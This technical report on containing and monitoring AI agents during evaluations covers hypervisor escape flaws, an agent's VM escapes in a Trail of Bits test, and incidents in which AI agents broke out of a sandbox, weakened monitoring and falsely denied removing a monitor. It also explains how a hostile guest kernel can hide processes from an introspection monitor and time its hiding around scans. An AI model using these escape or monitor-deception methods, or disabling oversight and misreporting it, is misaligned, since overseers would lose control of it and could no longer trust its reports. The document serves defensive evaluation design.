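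CVE-2024-54085 was a flaw in MegaRAC, the management controller firmware that AMI supplies to several server makers. An attacker who could reach the controller's management interface could bypass its login and gain the powers over the server described earlier. AMI released a fix in March 2025, but each server maker then had to adapt it and each owner had to install it. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It is therefore a more proven danger than Januscape or PwnEscape, although people who build sandboxes for AI have given it far less attention.

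### What it costs to find such a flaw

Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning in its search. pwn.ai says the search took three days and cost less than $700 in API fees. People directed the work, tested the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results.

Google's reward for a full KVM escape is more than 350 times the $700 in API fees. The comparison is rough, because the reward is a price and the $700 is only part of a cost. It leaves out the researchers' time and all the searches, by this team or others, that found nothing. Even if 50 searches failed for each success, the API fees for all 51 would be under $36,000, less than Vercel paid for the flaw. The main expense is now probably the skilled people who direct the search.

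Other results are similar but less relevant to hypervisors. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that another security firm spent about $25 to find a serious flaw in the website software WordPress. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that XBOW, a company with an automated system for finding flaws, found one in a part of the Linux kernel that few people had examined. The same article lists 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026 but does not specify how many are serious. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

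Defenders can run the same searches, so in the long run there may be fewer flaws left to find. The more immediate problem is the delay between a fix becoming public and operators installing it. For Januscape, 15 days passed between the fix in the main version of Linux and its release for the older supported versions. For PwnEscape, some suppliers had not finished releasing the fix three weeks after the developers accepted it. Meanwhile, Adel Ka, a security specialist at Perplexity, said he had rediscovered PwnEscape with an AI assistant in under two hours, after seeing a screenshot of the reward and giving the assistant a one-word hint. Yibelo replied that discussion on public mailing lists had made this much easier. That is fair, but most Linux fixes are public before most machines have them.

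### An agent against an ordinary virtual machine

In August the security firm Trail of Bits tested whether an AI agent could exploit this delay. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how a researcher gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber control of an ordinary QEMU guest on a Linux machine and told it to read a file on the host. The article counts three escapes:

- On the machine as the researcher normally ran it, the agent built its own exploit for Januscape, which had become public a few weeks before. It crashed the host and did not reach the file, so this is better described as a near miss.
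- After a kernel update, the agent escaped through libslirp, a library that connects guests to the network. It combined a known flaw with another that the library's developers had corrected without labelling it a security problem. The researcher's version of Debian had neither correction.
- After the researcher installed the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp, the agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped again. It used three flaws that were unknown when it found them, and a fourth that was fixed in the main version of Linux but not in Debian's.

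The set-up favoured the agent in some ways. The agent ran outside the guest and worked through a remote connection, so the researcher could restart the machine after a crash and let it continue. The same crash would cut off a model confined to the guest, and an alert evaluator might investigate. The host also ran an old version of Debian, though the third escape shows that updates alone would not have been enough. The agent then tried Firecracker, where it crashed the host but did not escape. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time, and recommends small, security-focused systems like Firecracker together with fast updates, restricted network access, active monitoring and time limits for agents.

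### Which layers failed in the AI incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The sandbox's limits on network access failed first, when the models found a previously unknown flaw in the server that relayed software downloads, according to *OpenAI's Model Escapes Sandbox, Breaches Hugging Face During Security Test* (2026). Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that a test like this should have no internet connection (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*).

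Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* mentions that Anthropic's agents also entered outside systems without permission. These cases arose from misconfigured evaluations.

In October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal monitoring during routine coding work. One suppressed safety alerts, and the other removed a monitor and then wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI traced the failure to how it enforced monitoring on the programs that its agents launch, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Those programs ran unmonitored even though the agents themselves were still monitored. OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down any workload that has not been shown to have adequate monitoring.

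None of these accounts identifies a hypervisor failure as a cause. This is only weak evidence that hypervisors are strong enough, because the agents had easier routes. In July they could reach the internet through a faulty server, and in October they could change the monitoring as part of their normal work. The clearest public example of an AI agent defeating a virtual machine is still the Trail of Bits test, in which a researcher asked the agent to do so.

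### Containers inside virtual machines

Some evaluators put one barrier inside another. AISI and researchers at the University of Oxford did this for SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 tests of whether an agent can escape from a container and read a file on the machine outside. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine. Leading models escaped when the container had common configuration mistakes, but they failed the tests that required attacking the kernel. The research dates from March 2026, and GPT-5.6-Cyber successfully attacked a host kernel in August, so later models may do considerably better.

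The outer virtual machine matters because many kernel flaws let a program in a container take over the machine whose kernel it shares. When several such flaws appeared in spring 2026, AWS (2026) had to prepare updates for most of its container services and for its ready-made deep learning systems. With an outer virtual machine, the attacker takes over only the guest's kernel and needs a second flaw to reach the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), which introduced SandboxEscapeBench, notes that the largest providers of AI services typically use microVMs like Firecracker, or gVisor. gVisor is a program that stands in for the kernel so that untrusted code has little direct contact with the real one.

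The two barriers are not fully independent if both use Linux. An agent without administrator rights in the guest can't use Januscape, ITScape or Zapscape directly, but Kim points out that a separate Linux flaw can supply those rights. A supplier that is slow to patch may leave both flaws open at once. If the harness runs in the same virtual machine as the container, an agent that escapes from the container can reach the scorer and the logs without attacking the hypervisor. To benefit from the outer barrier, the evaluator has to keep the harness, answer keys and records outside the virtual machine and give the guest only the network access that the task requires.

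## Does it help to place the monitor below the model's operating system?

An evaluator who keeps the harness outside the model's virtual machine can keep the monitor outside too. A monitor inside the virtual machine (the guest) can observe a lot, but an intruder who takes over the guest's kernel can switch it off or feed it false data. A monitor that only watches the guest's network traffic is harder to attack but observes much less. To get around this trade-off, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, moved the monitor out of the guest and had the hypervisor give it the guest's memory and processor registers, a method they called virtual machine introspection.

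The hypervisor separates the guest's software from everything outside it, so an intruder who controls the guest does not automatically control the monitor. The hypervisor can also stop certain operations before they take effect, such as a write to protected memory. If the monitor crashes, the hypervisor can pause the guest until the monitor restarts, whereas a guest usually keeps running unobserved when a monitor inside it crashes.

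Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire on a modified version of VMware Workstation. One of its six checks, the "lie detector", requested a list of running processes from the guest operating system and compared it with a list Livewire had built by reading the guest's memory. This was especially effective against rootkits (software that conceals an intruder), because all the rootkits they tested could hide processes. Another check made sensitive parts of the kernel's memory read-only and stopped every kernel backdoor in the test. The attacks were publicly available and not written with Livewire in mind, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work against an intruder who expects introspection.

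### From raw memory to a list of processes

A hypervisor can read the guest's memory only as raw bytes, without a list of the guest's processes or files. The meaning of those bytes depends on how the guest's kernel arranges its data. The difference between the bytes and what they represent is called the semantic gap. To interpret the bytes, the monitor needs the addresses of important records in the guest's exact kernel version and the position of each field inside them. Livewire took this information from the kernel's debugging data and interpreted it with an existing tool for analysing crashed Linux systems.

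Linux keeps a record of each process, and each record contains the address of the next. The monitor can list the processes as follows:

1. Find the address of the first record, called init_task, in the map.
2. Translate this address into a location in the guest's physical memory. The kernel's page tables hold the translations, and a processor register (cr3 on Intel and AMD chips) holds the location of the page tables.
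3. Read the bytes there and use the map to pick out the process's name, its number and the address of the next record.
4. Go to the next record and repeat until the chain returns to init_task.

Suppose the first record is at address 1000 and gives 5200 as the next address. The record at 5200 describes the model server and points to 3600. The record at 3600 describes a command shell and points back to 1000, so the monitor has found three processes.

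Each process record also leads to records of the process's open files, so the monitor can recover their names in the same way. But the files' contents may not be in memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran into this when they checked whether anyone had altered a running program such as the remote-login server. Part of the program could be on disk, so their check covered only the pages in memory.

### An honest hypervisor and a dishonest guest

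In the example above, an intruder who controls the guest's kernel can change the address in the model server's record from 3600 to 1000. The monitor then finds only two processes. The shell keeps running, because Linux uses a separate data structure to decide which process runs next. The monitor's list is wrong even though the hypervisor is intact and has returned every byte correctly.

Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014), in *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap*, used this kind of attack to separate two problems. The weak semantic gap, which they considered solved, is the engineering problem of reading a guest whose kernel keeps its data in the expected form. The strong semantic gap, which they considered open, is the problem of learning the truth about a guest whose kernel may be hostile. They found that all existing solutions to the semantic gap implicitly relied on the guest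 being benign, even though people often used introspection because they distrusted the guest.

A monitor can make it harder to hide a process. It can search all of the guest's memory for anything that looks like a process record, or compare the kernel's process list with information the guest has to give the hardware. For example, a process with its own page tables can't run until the processor loads them, so page tables that match no listed process suggest a hidden one. An intruder can get around this by running inside a legitimate process. An intruder who can change the kernel's behaviour might also swap two fields in every process record, so that the monitor's map no longer matches them. The hypervisor can block the obvious way to do this by preventing the guest from writing to its kernel's code. But the kernel also keeps the addresses of some of its functions among constantly changing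 data, where they are much harder to protect.

Timing is another weakness. According to Jain and colleagues, searching a snapshot of memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most monitors search only at intervals. One system took 50 milliseconds per scan and kept the slowdown to 1% by scanning every five seconds. At that rate, a process that lasts one second has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in a scan. An intruder who can predict the scans can hide more reliably by restoring the true list just before each one. Prediction may be feasible because reading a guest's memory disturbs the guest's timing. Stopping each suspicious write as it happens would remove the gap between scans, but the slowdown is acceptable only for memory that rarely changes.

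All of these deceptions require control of the guest's kernel, or at least the ability to write to its memory. A model confined to a container normally starts with neither. Until it breaks out, the external monitor's readings should be accurate, except that they miss what happens between scans. The intruder also can't erase records the monitor has already stored outside the guest. Introspection is therefore more useful for recording how an attack began than for describing a guest after the attacker has taken control of it.

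### What each position shows of an AI model

Introspection was designed to find intruders, so it tracks processes, files and network connections. AI evaluators also want to know what a model read, what it wrote and what it was representing internally. This adds a second semantic gap. Even if the guest's kernel is uncompromised, a prompt in the model server's memory appears only as bytes, and finding it requires knowing how the server lays out its data structures, which may change with each new version.

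The table compares four positions on the machine that runs the model server. The last row describes Argus, an NVIDIA product covered below.

| Where the monitor runs | Prompts and answers | Tool calls | Activations | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Full text | The model's request and any result sent back to it | Yes, through the framework | Control of the server or any layer below it |
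| Guest kernel | Bytes in the server's memory | Resulting processes, files and connections, if the tool runs in this guest | Copies in main memory, or more with the GPU driver's help | Control of the guest's kernel or any layer below it |
| Hypervisor | The same bytes, with more work to interpret them | The same effects, reconstructed from memory | Mostly just copies in main memory, if the guest controls the GPU directly | Control of the hypervisor or hardware, or deception by the guest's kernel |
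| Network processor running Argus | Not reported | Processes, arguments, files, connections and Bash commands, if the tool runs on this machine | Not reported | Control of the network processor, or deception by the host's kernel |

The model server's monitor has by far the best access to content. It can read a model's request to list a directory, but it can't verify what the command did. A kernel or hypervisor monitor can detect what the command did but not the reasoning that led to it. If the tool runs on a different machine, as an evaluator's sandbox often does, a monitor below the model server can detect only the network traffic between them, so the evaluator needs another monitor on the sandbox machine.

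Activations are the hardest thing to observe from below the operating system. Garfinkel and Rosenblum claimed that a guest has no state hidden from the monitor, but their design used only virtual devices, and the hypervisor handled every request to them. Operators often assign a GPU directly to a guest for speed. Once the hypervisor has set this up, the guest's driver sends commands to the GPU without going through the hypervisor each time. The weights and activations stay mostly in the GPU's memory. The hypervisor can read the prompt and the answer if it can find them in the guest's main memory, but it can observe little of the computation in between. It may be able to read the GPU's memory, but to locate a particular activation it would need records kept by the driver, which is part of the guest.

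The model server could copy its activations into main memory for the hypervisor to read. In a model with 60 layers, copying one vector of 8,192 bytes per layer would produce about half a megabyte per token (a word or part of a word), or roughly half a gigabyte per second at 1,000 tokens per second, which is manageable. But the server would choose what to copy, so the monitor would again depend on the software it was supposed to check. Guillotine proposes special hardware that lets its hypervisor inspect the cores running the model. Encrypting the guest's memory removes even the hypervisor's usual ability to read that memory.

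### Using the outer monitor to guard the inner one

The model server gives a content monitor the best view but the least protection, so one sensible arrangement is to leave the monitor there and use an outside monitor to check that nobody has changed it. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes an outside monitor of this kind, which runs on a separate processor on the network card. It hashes a chosen process's read-only memory, then repeats the calculation at regular intervals (every three seconds in the guide's example) and reports any difference.

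The correct hashes come from files that the operator generates on the monitored machine at "time 0", when it is supposedly still safe. If the machine was already compromised by then, the monitor may accept an altered program as correct. The check also leaves out memory that the process is allowed to change. Much of a typical model server is written in Python, which keeps its translated instructions in ordinary writable memory. The hashes would therefore cover the Python interpreter and compiled libraries, but probably not a monitor written in Python.

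Even a simple outside check might have helped in OpenAI's October incident, in which programs launched by its agents ran unmonitored. A monitor that reads the kernel's process list doesn't need each new program to be enrolled, so it could have shown that these programs were running, though not whether they were doing anything wrong. It would also have been harder for the agents to remove, as long as their normal work didn't give them access to the hypervisor or the network card.

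### A monitor on the network card

NVIDIA's BlueField is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. In April 2025, the company introduced DOCA Argus, a monitor that runs on this card and inspects the server the card is plugged into (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia introduces DOCA Argus to bring real-time threat detection to AI infrastructure*, 2025). Jain and colleagues describe an earlier research system, Copilot, in which an add-in card copied a machine's memory and sent it to a second machine for checking.

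Argus reads the server's main memory directly, without using its processor or installing software on it. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it identifies the server's Linux version, applies the matching memory map and reconstructs processes, open files and network connections, much as a hypervisor monitor would. It also hashes the programs and libraries that run, and raises an alert if a container runs a program that was not in its original image. It reports each GPU's hardware model and connections, along with operating measurements once a second by default. The list of data it reports has no field for prompts, model answers or activations. According to an earlier edition of the guide, Argus does not access user data.

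Argus could still record much of what an agent does through its tools. If an agent starts a program on the monitored server, Argus can report the program's full command line and the files it opens. It can also report commands typed into Bash, the usual Linux shell, but not those typed into other shells. Argus waits between scans, so it may miss a command that finishes quickly. Command lines can contain passwords, so Argus's records may need as much protection as the evaluation's own logs.

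In a post about its security products, NVIDIA calls the server's memory the "authoritative source of truth" and says that detection remains intact even if the operating system is compromised. Memory does show which bytes it holds, but the records those bytes form may be false, so a hostile kernel can mislead Argus in the same way that it would mislead a hypervisor monitor. Argus has an alert for hidden processes, although the guide does not explain how it finds them. NVIDIA also says that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other approaches that install nothing on the server, but it does not describe the test behind this figure. There seem to be no independent tests of Argus.

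A device on the network card has two further disadvantages compared with a hypervisor. First, it can't read the processor's registers, including the one that locates the page tables. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield*, the documentation for a related software library, describes an optional file that contains this location and that the operator generates on the monitored machine. The library can work without the file but starts more slowly.

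The other handicap is the hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. Operators following the Argus guide put this unit into "passthrough" mode by editing the server's startup settings, so the monitor's access depends on a setting that the server's own kernel applies. An intruder who controlled that kernel could probably stop the card from reading memory, and might be able to give it a clean copy of some memory to read instead. Argus reports an error when it fails to collect information, and an evaluator should treat such an error as a possible attack. Passthrough mode may also give other devices in the server freer access to memory, which is a drawback on a machine with several GPUs.

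### What the exchange costs

Moving the monitor below the guest's kernel removes the need to trust that kernel to keep the monitor running and unaltered. Relying on the monitor's picture of the guest still requires trusting the kernel, unless the monitor can check that picture against something the guest can't fake. The monitor's integrity and the accuracy of its picture also now depend on the inspection code.

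That code is an attractive target because it interprets data that an attacker may have written. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treated everything from the guest as "tainted". A malformed record might exploit a memory error in the monitor, or a circular chain of records might keep it running forever. They ran the part that interprets the guest's memory as a separate process with few rights, so that the rest of Livewire could stop and restart it. They also recommended isolating the whole monitor from the hypervisor, for example in its own virtual machine, and described a compromise of the hypervisor as a "catastrophic failure". They still had to add code to the hypervisor to support introspection, and any such addition can introduce a flaw.

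Whether it is worth moving the monitor below the operating system depends on three probabilities. Let g be the chance that a model takes over the guest's kernel, m the chance that it then uses the kernel to deceive an outside monitor, and x the chance that it gets into the hypervisor through the inspection code. If any takeover of the kernel defeats an internal monitor, that monitor fails with probability g, while the outside monitor fails with probability of roughly gm + x. With made-up values of 0.10 for g and 0.5 for m, the outside monitor fails less often as long as x is below 0.05. A well-isolated monitor should easily meet that condition, but a breach of the hypervisor is the worse failure because it lets the model reach the host's logs and every other guest.

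Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought the hypervisor was a safe place for a monitor partly because it could be small, and cited examples of about 30,000 lines of code. Jain and colleagues compared a larger hypervisor, Xen, with Linux. Xen 4.4 had 500,000 lines, and Xen had 24 published vulnerabilities between 2006 and early 2014. A Linux kernel of the time had 12 million lines, and Linux had 903 vulnerabilities. That is 48 vulnerabilities per million lines for Xen and 75 for Linux, so most of Xen's advantage came from its smaller size. KVM benefits less from this because it is part of the Linux kernel.

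Argus avoids adding code to the hypervisor, but the network card, its firmware and its operating system must also be trusted. According to NVIDIA's deployment documentation, the Argus container needs full privileges on the card to read all of the server's memory, and by default it scans every system on the server. An intruder who took over the card could therefore look for answer keys in any guest whose memory the card can read.

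The evaluator also needs permission to install the monitor. In a rented virtual machine, the cloud company controls the real hypervisor and the network card. The evaluator could run a second hypervisor inside the rented machine and put the monitor there, but this brings back the risks of nested virtualization.

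## Can a hypervisor be proved correct?

A monitor outside the guest depends on the hypervisor, but years of testing did not remove Januscape from KVM. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification, can give stronger evidence than testing. A full-size hypervisor is still too large to prove line by line, so engineers move the code that isolates the guests into a small core and prove it correct. Since June 2026, AWS has used such a core on servers that anyone can rent.

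Testing can cover only a small sample of what a hypervisor might encounter. A request containing two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A proof covers every value at once by treating the numbers as symbols, as in algebra.

### What such a proof contains

The specification describes in mathematical terms what each operation should do, but not how. For an operation that gives a page of memory to a guest, it might require that no guest owns the page beforehand. Afterwards the new guest must own it, the page must contain only zeros, and nothing else may have changed. The last condition rules out every unintended side effect.

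The next part, refinement, is a proof that the code never does anything the specification forbids. The specification might record the owner of each page in a simple list, while the code uses tables and pointers. The engineers define when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. They then prove that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step to a state that matches the code's new one. If the two match at the start, they match after any number of steps.

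A precise specification can still be insecure, so the engineers also need an isolation theorem, a proof that a system following the specification keeps its guests apart. People write most of these proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq that checks every step. Usually only a small part of the assistant can accept a theorem as proved, so a bug elsewhere should not let an invalid proof through.

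### Two guests on one machine

Suppose that guest A owns page 30 of the physical memory and guest B owns page 31. Let view_B(s) be everything B can observe when the machine is in state s, such as its memory, its registers and the hypervisor's replies. Let step(s, x) be the state that follows action x. One half of isolation is integrity:

view_B(step(s, x)) = view_B(s), for every state s and every action x by A

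A can write to page 30 without affecting B's view. If A requests access to page 31, the hypervisor has to refuse, because A could otherwise change what B reads. The proof has to cover both cases and every malformed request. If no single action by A changes B's view, no sequence of A's actions can change it either.

Integrity alone doesn't keep A's data secret, because the hypervisor may legitimately change B's view and reveal something about A in the process. The other half of isolation, confidentiality, compares two possible states of the machine, s and t:

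if view_B(s) = view_B(t), then view_B(step(s, x)) = view_B(step(t, x)), for every action x by anyone

Suppose page 30 contains a secret number, 7 in s and 9 in t, and B's view is the same in both. A shuts down and the hypervisor gives page 30 to B. If the hypervisor doesn't erase the page first, B reads 7 in s and 9 in t, so the condition fails. If the hypervisor erases it, B reads 0 in both. The condition also rules out leaks that don't copy the secret, such as a program that sets a public register to 1 only when a private register has a certain value.

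Real guests also send information on purpose, for example over a network, so practical theorems allow a list of permitted disclosures. If an evaluator puts the model's sandbox in guest A and the harness in guest B, the theorem guarantees that A can't change a score in B's memory. But the harness has to read the output of A's commands, and a bug in the code that reads it could let A take control of the harness without violating the theorem.

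### seL4

According to its developers, seL4 was the first complete general-purpose operating system kernel with a proof that its code follows its specification. It is a microkernel, a small kernel that leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C.

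The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for general tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six. Student use and work to adapt the kernel to other processors had already revealed 16 defects, and the verification found another 144. The proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, whatever programs run on it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

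Klein and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes in the specification can survive such a proof. But they argued that their specification was easier to check than the C code because it was a third of the size and used simpler concepts. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, the developers have since observed no bugs in the verified parts, although they still test the rest.

The 2009 proof did not make seL4 a replacement for a cloud hypervisor. It covered a single processor core and did not yet connect a separate access-control proof to the C code. In 2021, the version of seL4 with proved isolation still could not run virtual machines, according to *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues).

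### Retrofitting KVM

Li and colleagues tried to add a proof to KVM, a hypervisor already in use. KVM and the Linux kernel around it had more than two million lines of code. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving all of it would take about 2,500 person-years, and probably more because large programs have more interactions between their parts.

Li and colleagues instead divided KVM on Arm processors into a small core, KCore, and everything else, including the host's Linux kernel. They call the result SeKVM. KCore runs with higher privileges than Linux and controls access to the guests' memory and registers. When it gives a page to a guest, it removes the page from the memory that Linux can reach. Linux still provides the guest's virtual devices and manages the machine, but an attacker who takes over Linux can't read or change the guest's private data.

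KCore has 3,800 lines of code, not counting an encryption library that other researchers had verified. The division took one person-year, and the proof, which is 32,700 lines of Coq, took two. Basic hypervisor operations took 17% to 28% longer than in ordinary KVM. In most tests, real applications ran less than 10% slower on SeKVM than without a hypervisor.

They found most of the bugs while proving isolation, not while proving refinement. In one case, Linux offered a guest a 2-megabyte page made up of 512 smaller pages, and KCore checked the ownership of only the first of these. Proving that the code followed its specification would not have been enough, because the specification itself could be insecure.

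With several processor cores, a proof can also miss a temporary error. Suppose that page 5 of guest B's memory should map to physical page 30, but faulty code first maps it to page 31, which contains guest A's data, and corrects the mapping a moment later. B may have read page 31 from another core in the meantime. Li and colleagues point out that earlier methods would have accepted this code as equivalent to the correct version. Their method requires the specification to include every intermediate change that another core could observe.

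### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has applied a similar division to a commercial cloud. Its Nitro Hypervisor had kept customers apart since 2017, but it also handled device drivers and AWS-specific features. AWS has now moved isolation into a small component beneath the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the component as a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal program that keeps parts of a system apart and leaves all other decisions to other software.

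The engine's main tool is the set of second-stage address tables, which the processor uses to translate what a guest treats as physical memory into real locations. Mulligan explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) that the engine controls these tables. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which guests to create, how much memory they get and when they run. When a decision affects a guest's memory or registers, the hypervisor must send a request to the engine, which checks it before acting. Compromising the larger hypervisor should therefore not give an attacker direct access to the guests' data.

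AWS designed the engine for verification from the start. The developers wrote it in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and left out features that would complicate the proof. For each verified operation, they proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the starting conditions hold, the code finishes and produces the specified result. For example, a guest's virtual processor that tries to switch itself on is already on, so the engine must return a particular error and change nothing else.

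The developers also proved forms of integrity and confidentiality like those above, with exceptions for permitted disclosures. They used two other verification tools for the locks that coordinate the processor cores. The Isabelle models, specifications and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine in December 2025, and about 330,000 by its general release in June 2026. An off-the-shelf laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, but people still have to judge whether the specification captures what customers need.

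The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan claimed correctness for "all operations" when he announced it in December, but in their 2026 conference abstract, Becker, Chong and colleagues list only the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility operations and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They have yet to cover the management of PCI devices (the usual connection for network cards and GPUs) and the virtual interrupt controller. The second omission is notable because ITScape was a flaw in KVM's emulation of an interrupt controller on Arm.

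Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. This is true only in the sense that AWS has verified much of the Isolation Engine, the component responsible for isolation. The Nitro Hypervisor, which runs above the engine and schedules the guests, has no such proof. A fault there could pause an evaluation or prevent it from finishing, even if the engine kept every guest's data private.

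Outside scrutiny of the engine is still limited. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group as independent validation of AWS's claims, but the engine did not exist at the time of that review. AWS has published a white paper on the engine and the general tools behind the proof. It also plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would be a better test.

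### What the proofs assume or omit

| Part of the system | seL4 (2009) | SeKVM (2021) | Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Assumed correct | Assumed to behave as the model describes | Assumed correct |
| Compiler | Assumed correct | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |
| Boot | About 1,200 lines of startup code without a proof | System assumed sound at the start | Not among the operations listed as proved |
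| Side channels | Not covered, as the proof does not model caches | Explicitly excluded | Handled by hardware separation, not by proof |
| Devices | Drivers run as ordinary programs outside the kernel | Proved limits on devices' access to memory | Management of PCI devices not yet proved |

All three proofs mainly cover source code and rely on the compiler assumption, so they don't rule out Thompson's attack. A tester could check for the attack with Wheeler's second-compiler method, but would need both the source code and the compiled program.

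The hardware assumption is harder to check. A proof uses a mathematical model of the processor, so it can miss a leak caused by anything the model leaves out. Li and colleagues cite CertiKOS, another verified kernel, whose model did not include how the processor reads shared page tables while software on another core changes them.

Side channels are a particular concern for answer keys because an attacker could learn a secret from timing without breaking any of the proved rules. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which customers' machines never share a core's closest caches or run threads on the same group of cores at once. This removes the leaks that depend on sharing those parts, but it doesn't rule out leaks through other shared parts of the server.

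A proof also can't show a customer which software a particular server is running. Attestation is meant to show that, so an evaluator who doesn't want to take the cloud company's word needs both.

### What an evaluator can use today

The engine is always on for Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose Arm processor. The first machines to use it, M9g and M9gd, are also general-purpose, and AWS has not announced the engine for GPU machines. AWS says that its staff have no means of accessing customers' data on several types of GPU machine, as AWSInsider (2024) reports, but that claim is based on the design of the Nitro System, not on this proof. Even if AWS brought the engine to GPU machines, the proof would need to cover PCI devices before it showed much about the GPU.

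An evaluator could still run the harness on one Graviton5 machine and the model's sandbox on another. If both were on the same physical server, the engine would keep them apart. The evaluator would not need to run a second hypervisor inside a rented machine, and so would avoid the memory code that contained Januscape and Zapscape. The tasks would have to work on Arm processors, and the two machines should be able to exchange only the messages the evaluation requires.

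This would protect the scorer and its answer keys from a model that took over the sandbox's kernel, but it would not protect a local model server on a separate GPU machine.

### Is a secure hypervisor easier than it appears?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that it is. Their working paper examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI, which may require software that works correctly on a rival's machines. They acknowledge that Linux has millions of lines and has had more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years, but they give several reasons for optimism:

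- Cloud companies depend on hypervisors, so researchers have studied them closely.
- Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines exposed to attack.
- An operating system for checking AI rules could leave out many drivers and other features that a general-purpose system needs.
- Developers might be able to verify such a small system formally.
- Secure hypervisors would also help protect model weights from theft, which could attract funding.

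They also interviewed a security expert in 2024 who was confident that a hypervisor like KVM would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing. The flaws found in 2026 count heavily against using KVM as the example. Januscape went unnoticed for almost 16 years, even though Google offered a reward for a full escape during the last two. The expert could reply that few people had reviewed the code for nested virtualization, so it had not been extensively audited. But KVM also depends on the Linux kernel around it, and an audit of the hypervisor alone would have missed PwnEscape, which was in the kernel's network code.

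The argument for limiting a hypervisor's functions is stronger. A system without nested virtualization would have avoided Januscape and Zapscape, and one that didn't pass guests' packets through Linux's general network code would have avoided PwnEscape. Removing features would not have been enough to avoid ITScape, because a guest normally needs some form of interrupt controller.

SeKVM's design could have limited the damage from flaws like ITScape and PwnEscape, because the code they affect would be on the Linux side of the division. An attacker who took over Linux still couldn't read another guest's private memory. However, a harness running directly on the host would also be on the Linux side, so the evaluator would have to put it in its own guest, which would need to encrypt its disk and network traffic. Even then, Linux could delete the encrypted logs, so the evaluator would need a copy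 elsewhere.

The case for formal verification is stronger than when Baker and colleagues wrote, because AWS has shown that a company can build and run a formally verified component commercially. Cost no longer looks like the main obstacle. SeKVM took three person-years, including the changes to KVM, which is little for a government or a large AI company. Keeping the proof up to date may be harder. SeKVM used Linux 4.18, and every change to a hypervisor's verified core may require changes to the proof.

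How much a proof helps depends on the adversary. An evaluator worried about the model or another cloud customer can reasonably assume that neither has altered the processor. Baker and colleagues also consider a state that might control the chip's designer or manufacturer, and so could break the hardware assumption behind all these proofs. They therefore propose inspecting the chips as well, for example by taking samples apart layer by layer and scanning them under a microscope.

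## Can separate processor cores replace a shared hypervisor?

A hypervisor is complicated partly because its guests share hardware. When two guests take turns on one processor core, the hypervisor has to schedule them, save and restore their registers, and send each interrupt to the right guest. Each guest also leaves traces in the core's caches that the other may be able to read. Engineers can try to prove that the hypervisor handles all this correctly, or they can give each guest its own cores, memory and devices so that the hypervisor has little left to do.

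Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) found in *Core slicing* that Amazon and Microsoft already rent out most virtual machines with whole cores and a fixed amount of memory, rather than sharing these between machines. The hypervisor on such a server mainly enforces a division of cores and memory that doesn't change while the virtual machines run, and simpler hardware could enforce it instead.

### NoHype

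*NoHype*, a 2010 paper by Keller, Szefer and colleagues, proposed running cloud servers without a hypervisor beneath their guests. Each core runs only one guest. The processor's second-stage address tables, the same kind that AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine controls, confine each guest to its share of memory. The cloud company's software fills in these tables when the guest starts and doesn't need to change them afterwards. Each guest also gets its own virtual network card, provided by a physical card that appears to the server as several cards.

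A management program still starts and stops guests from a separate core, but a running guest can't call it. If the guest does something that would normally require a hypervisor, such as trying to use memory outside its share, the processor switches to a short routine that shuts the guest down.

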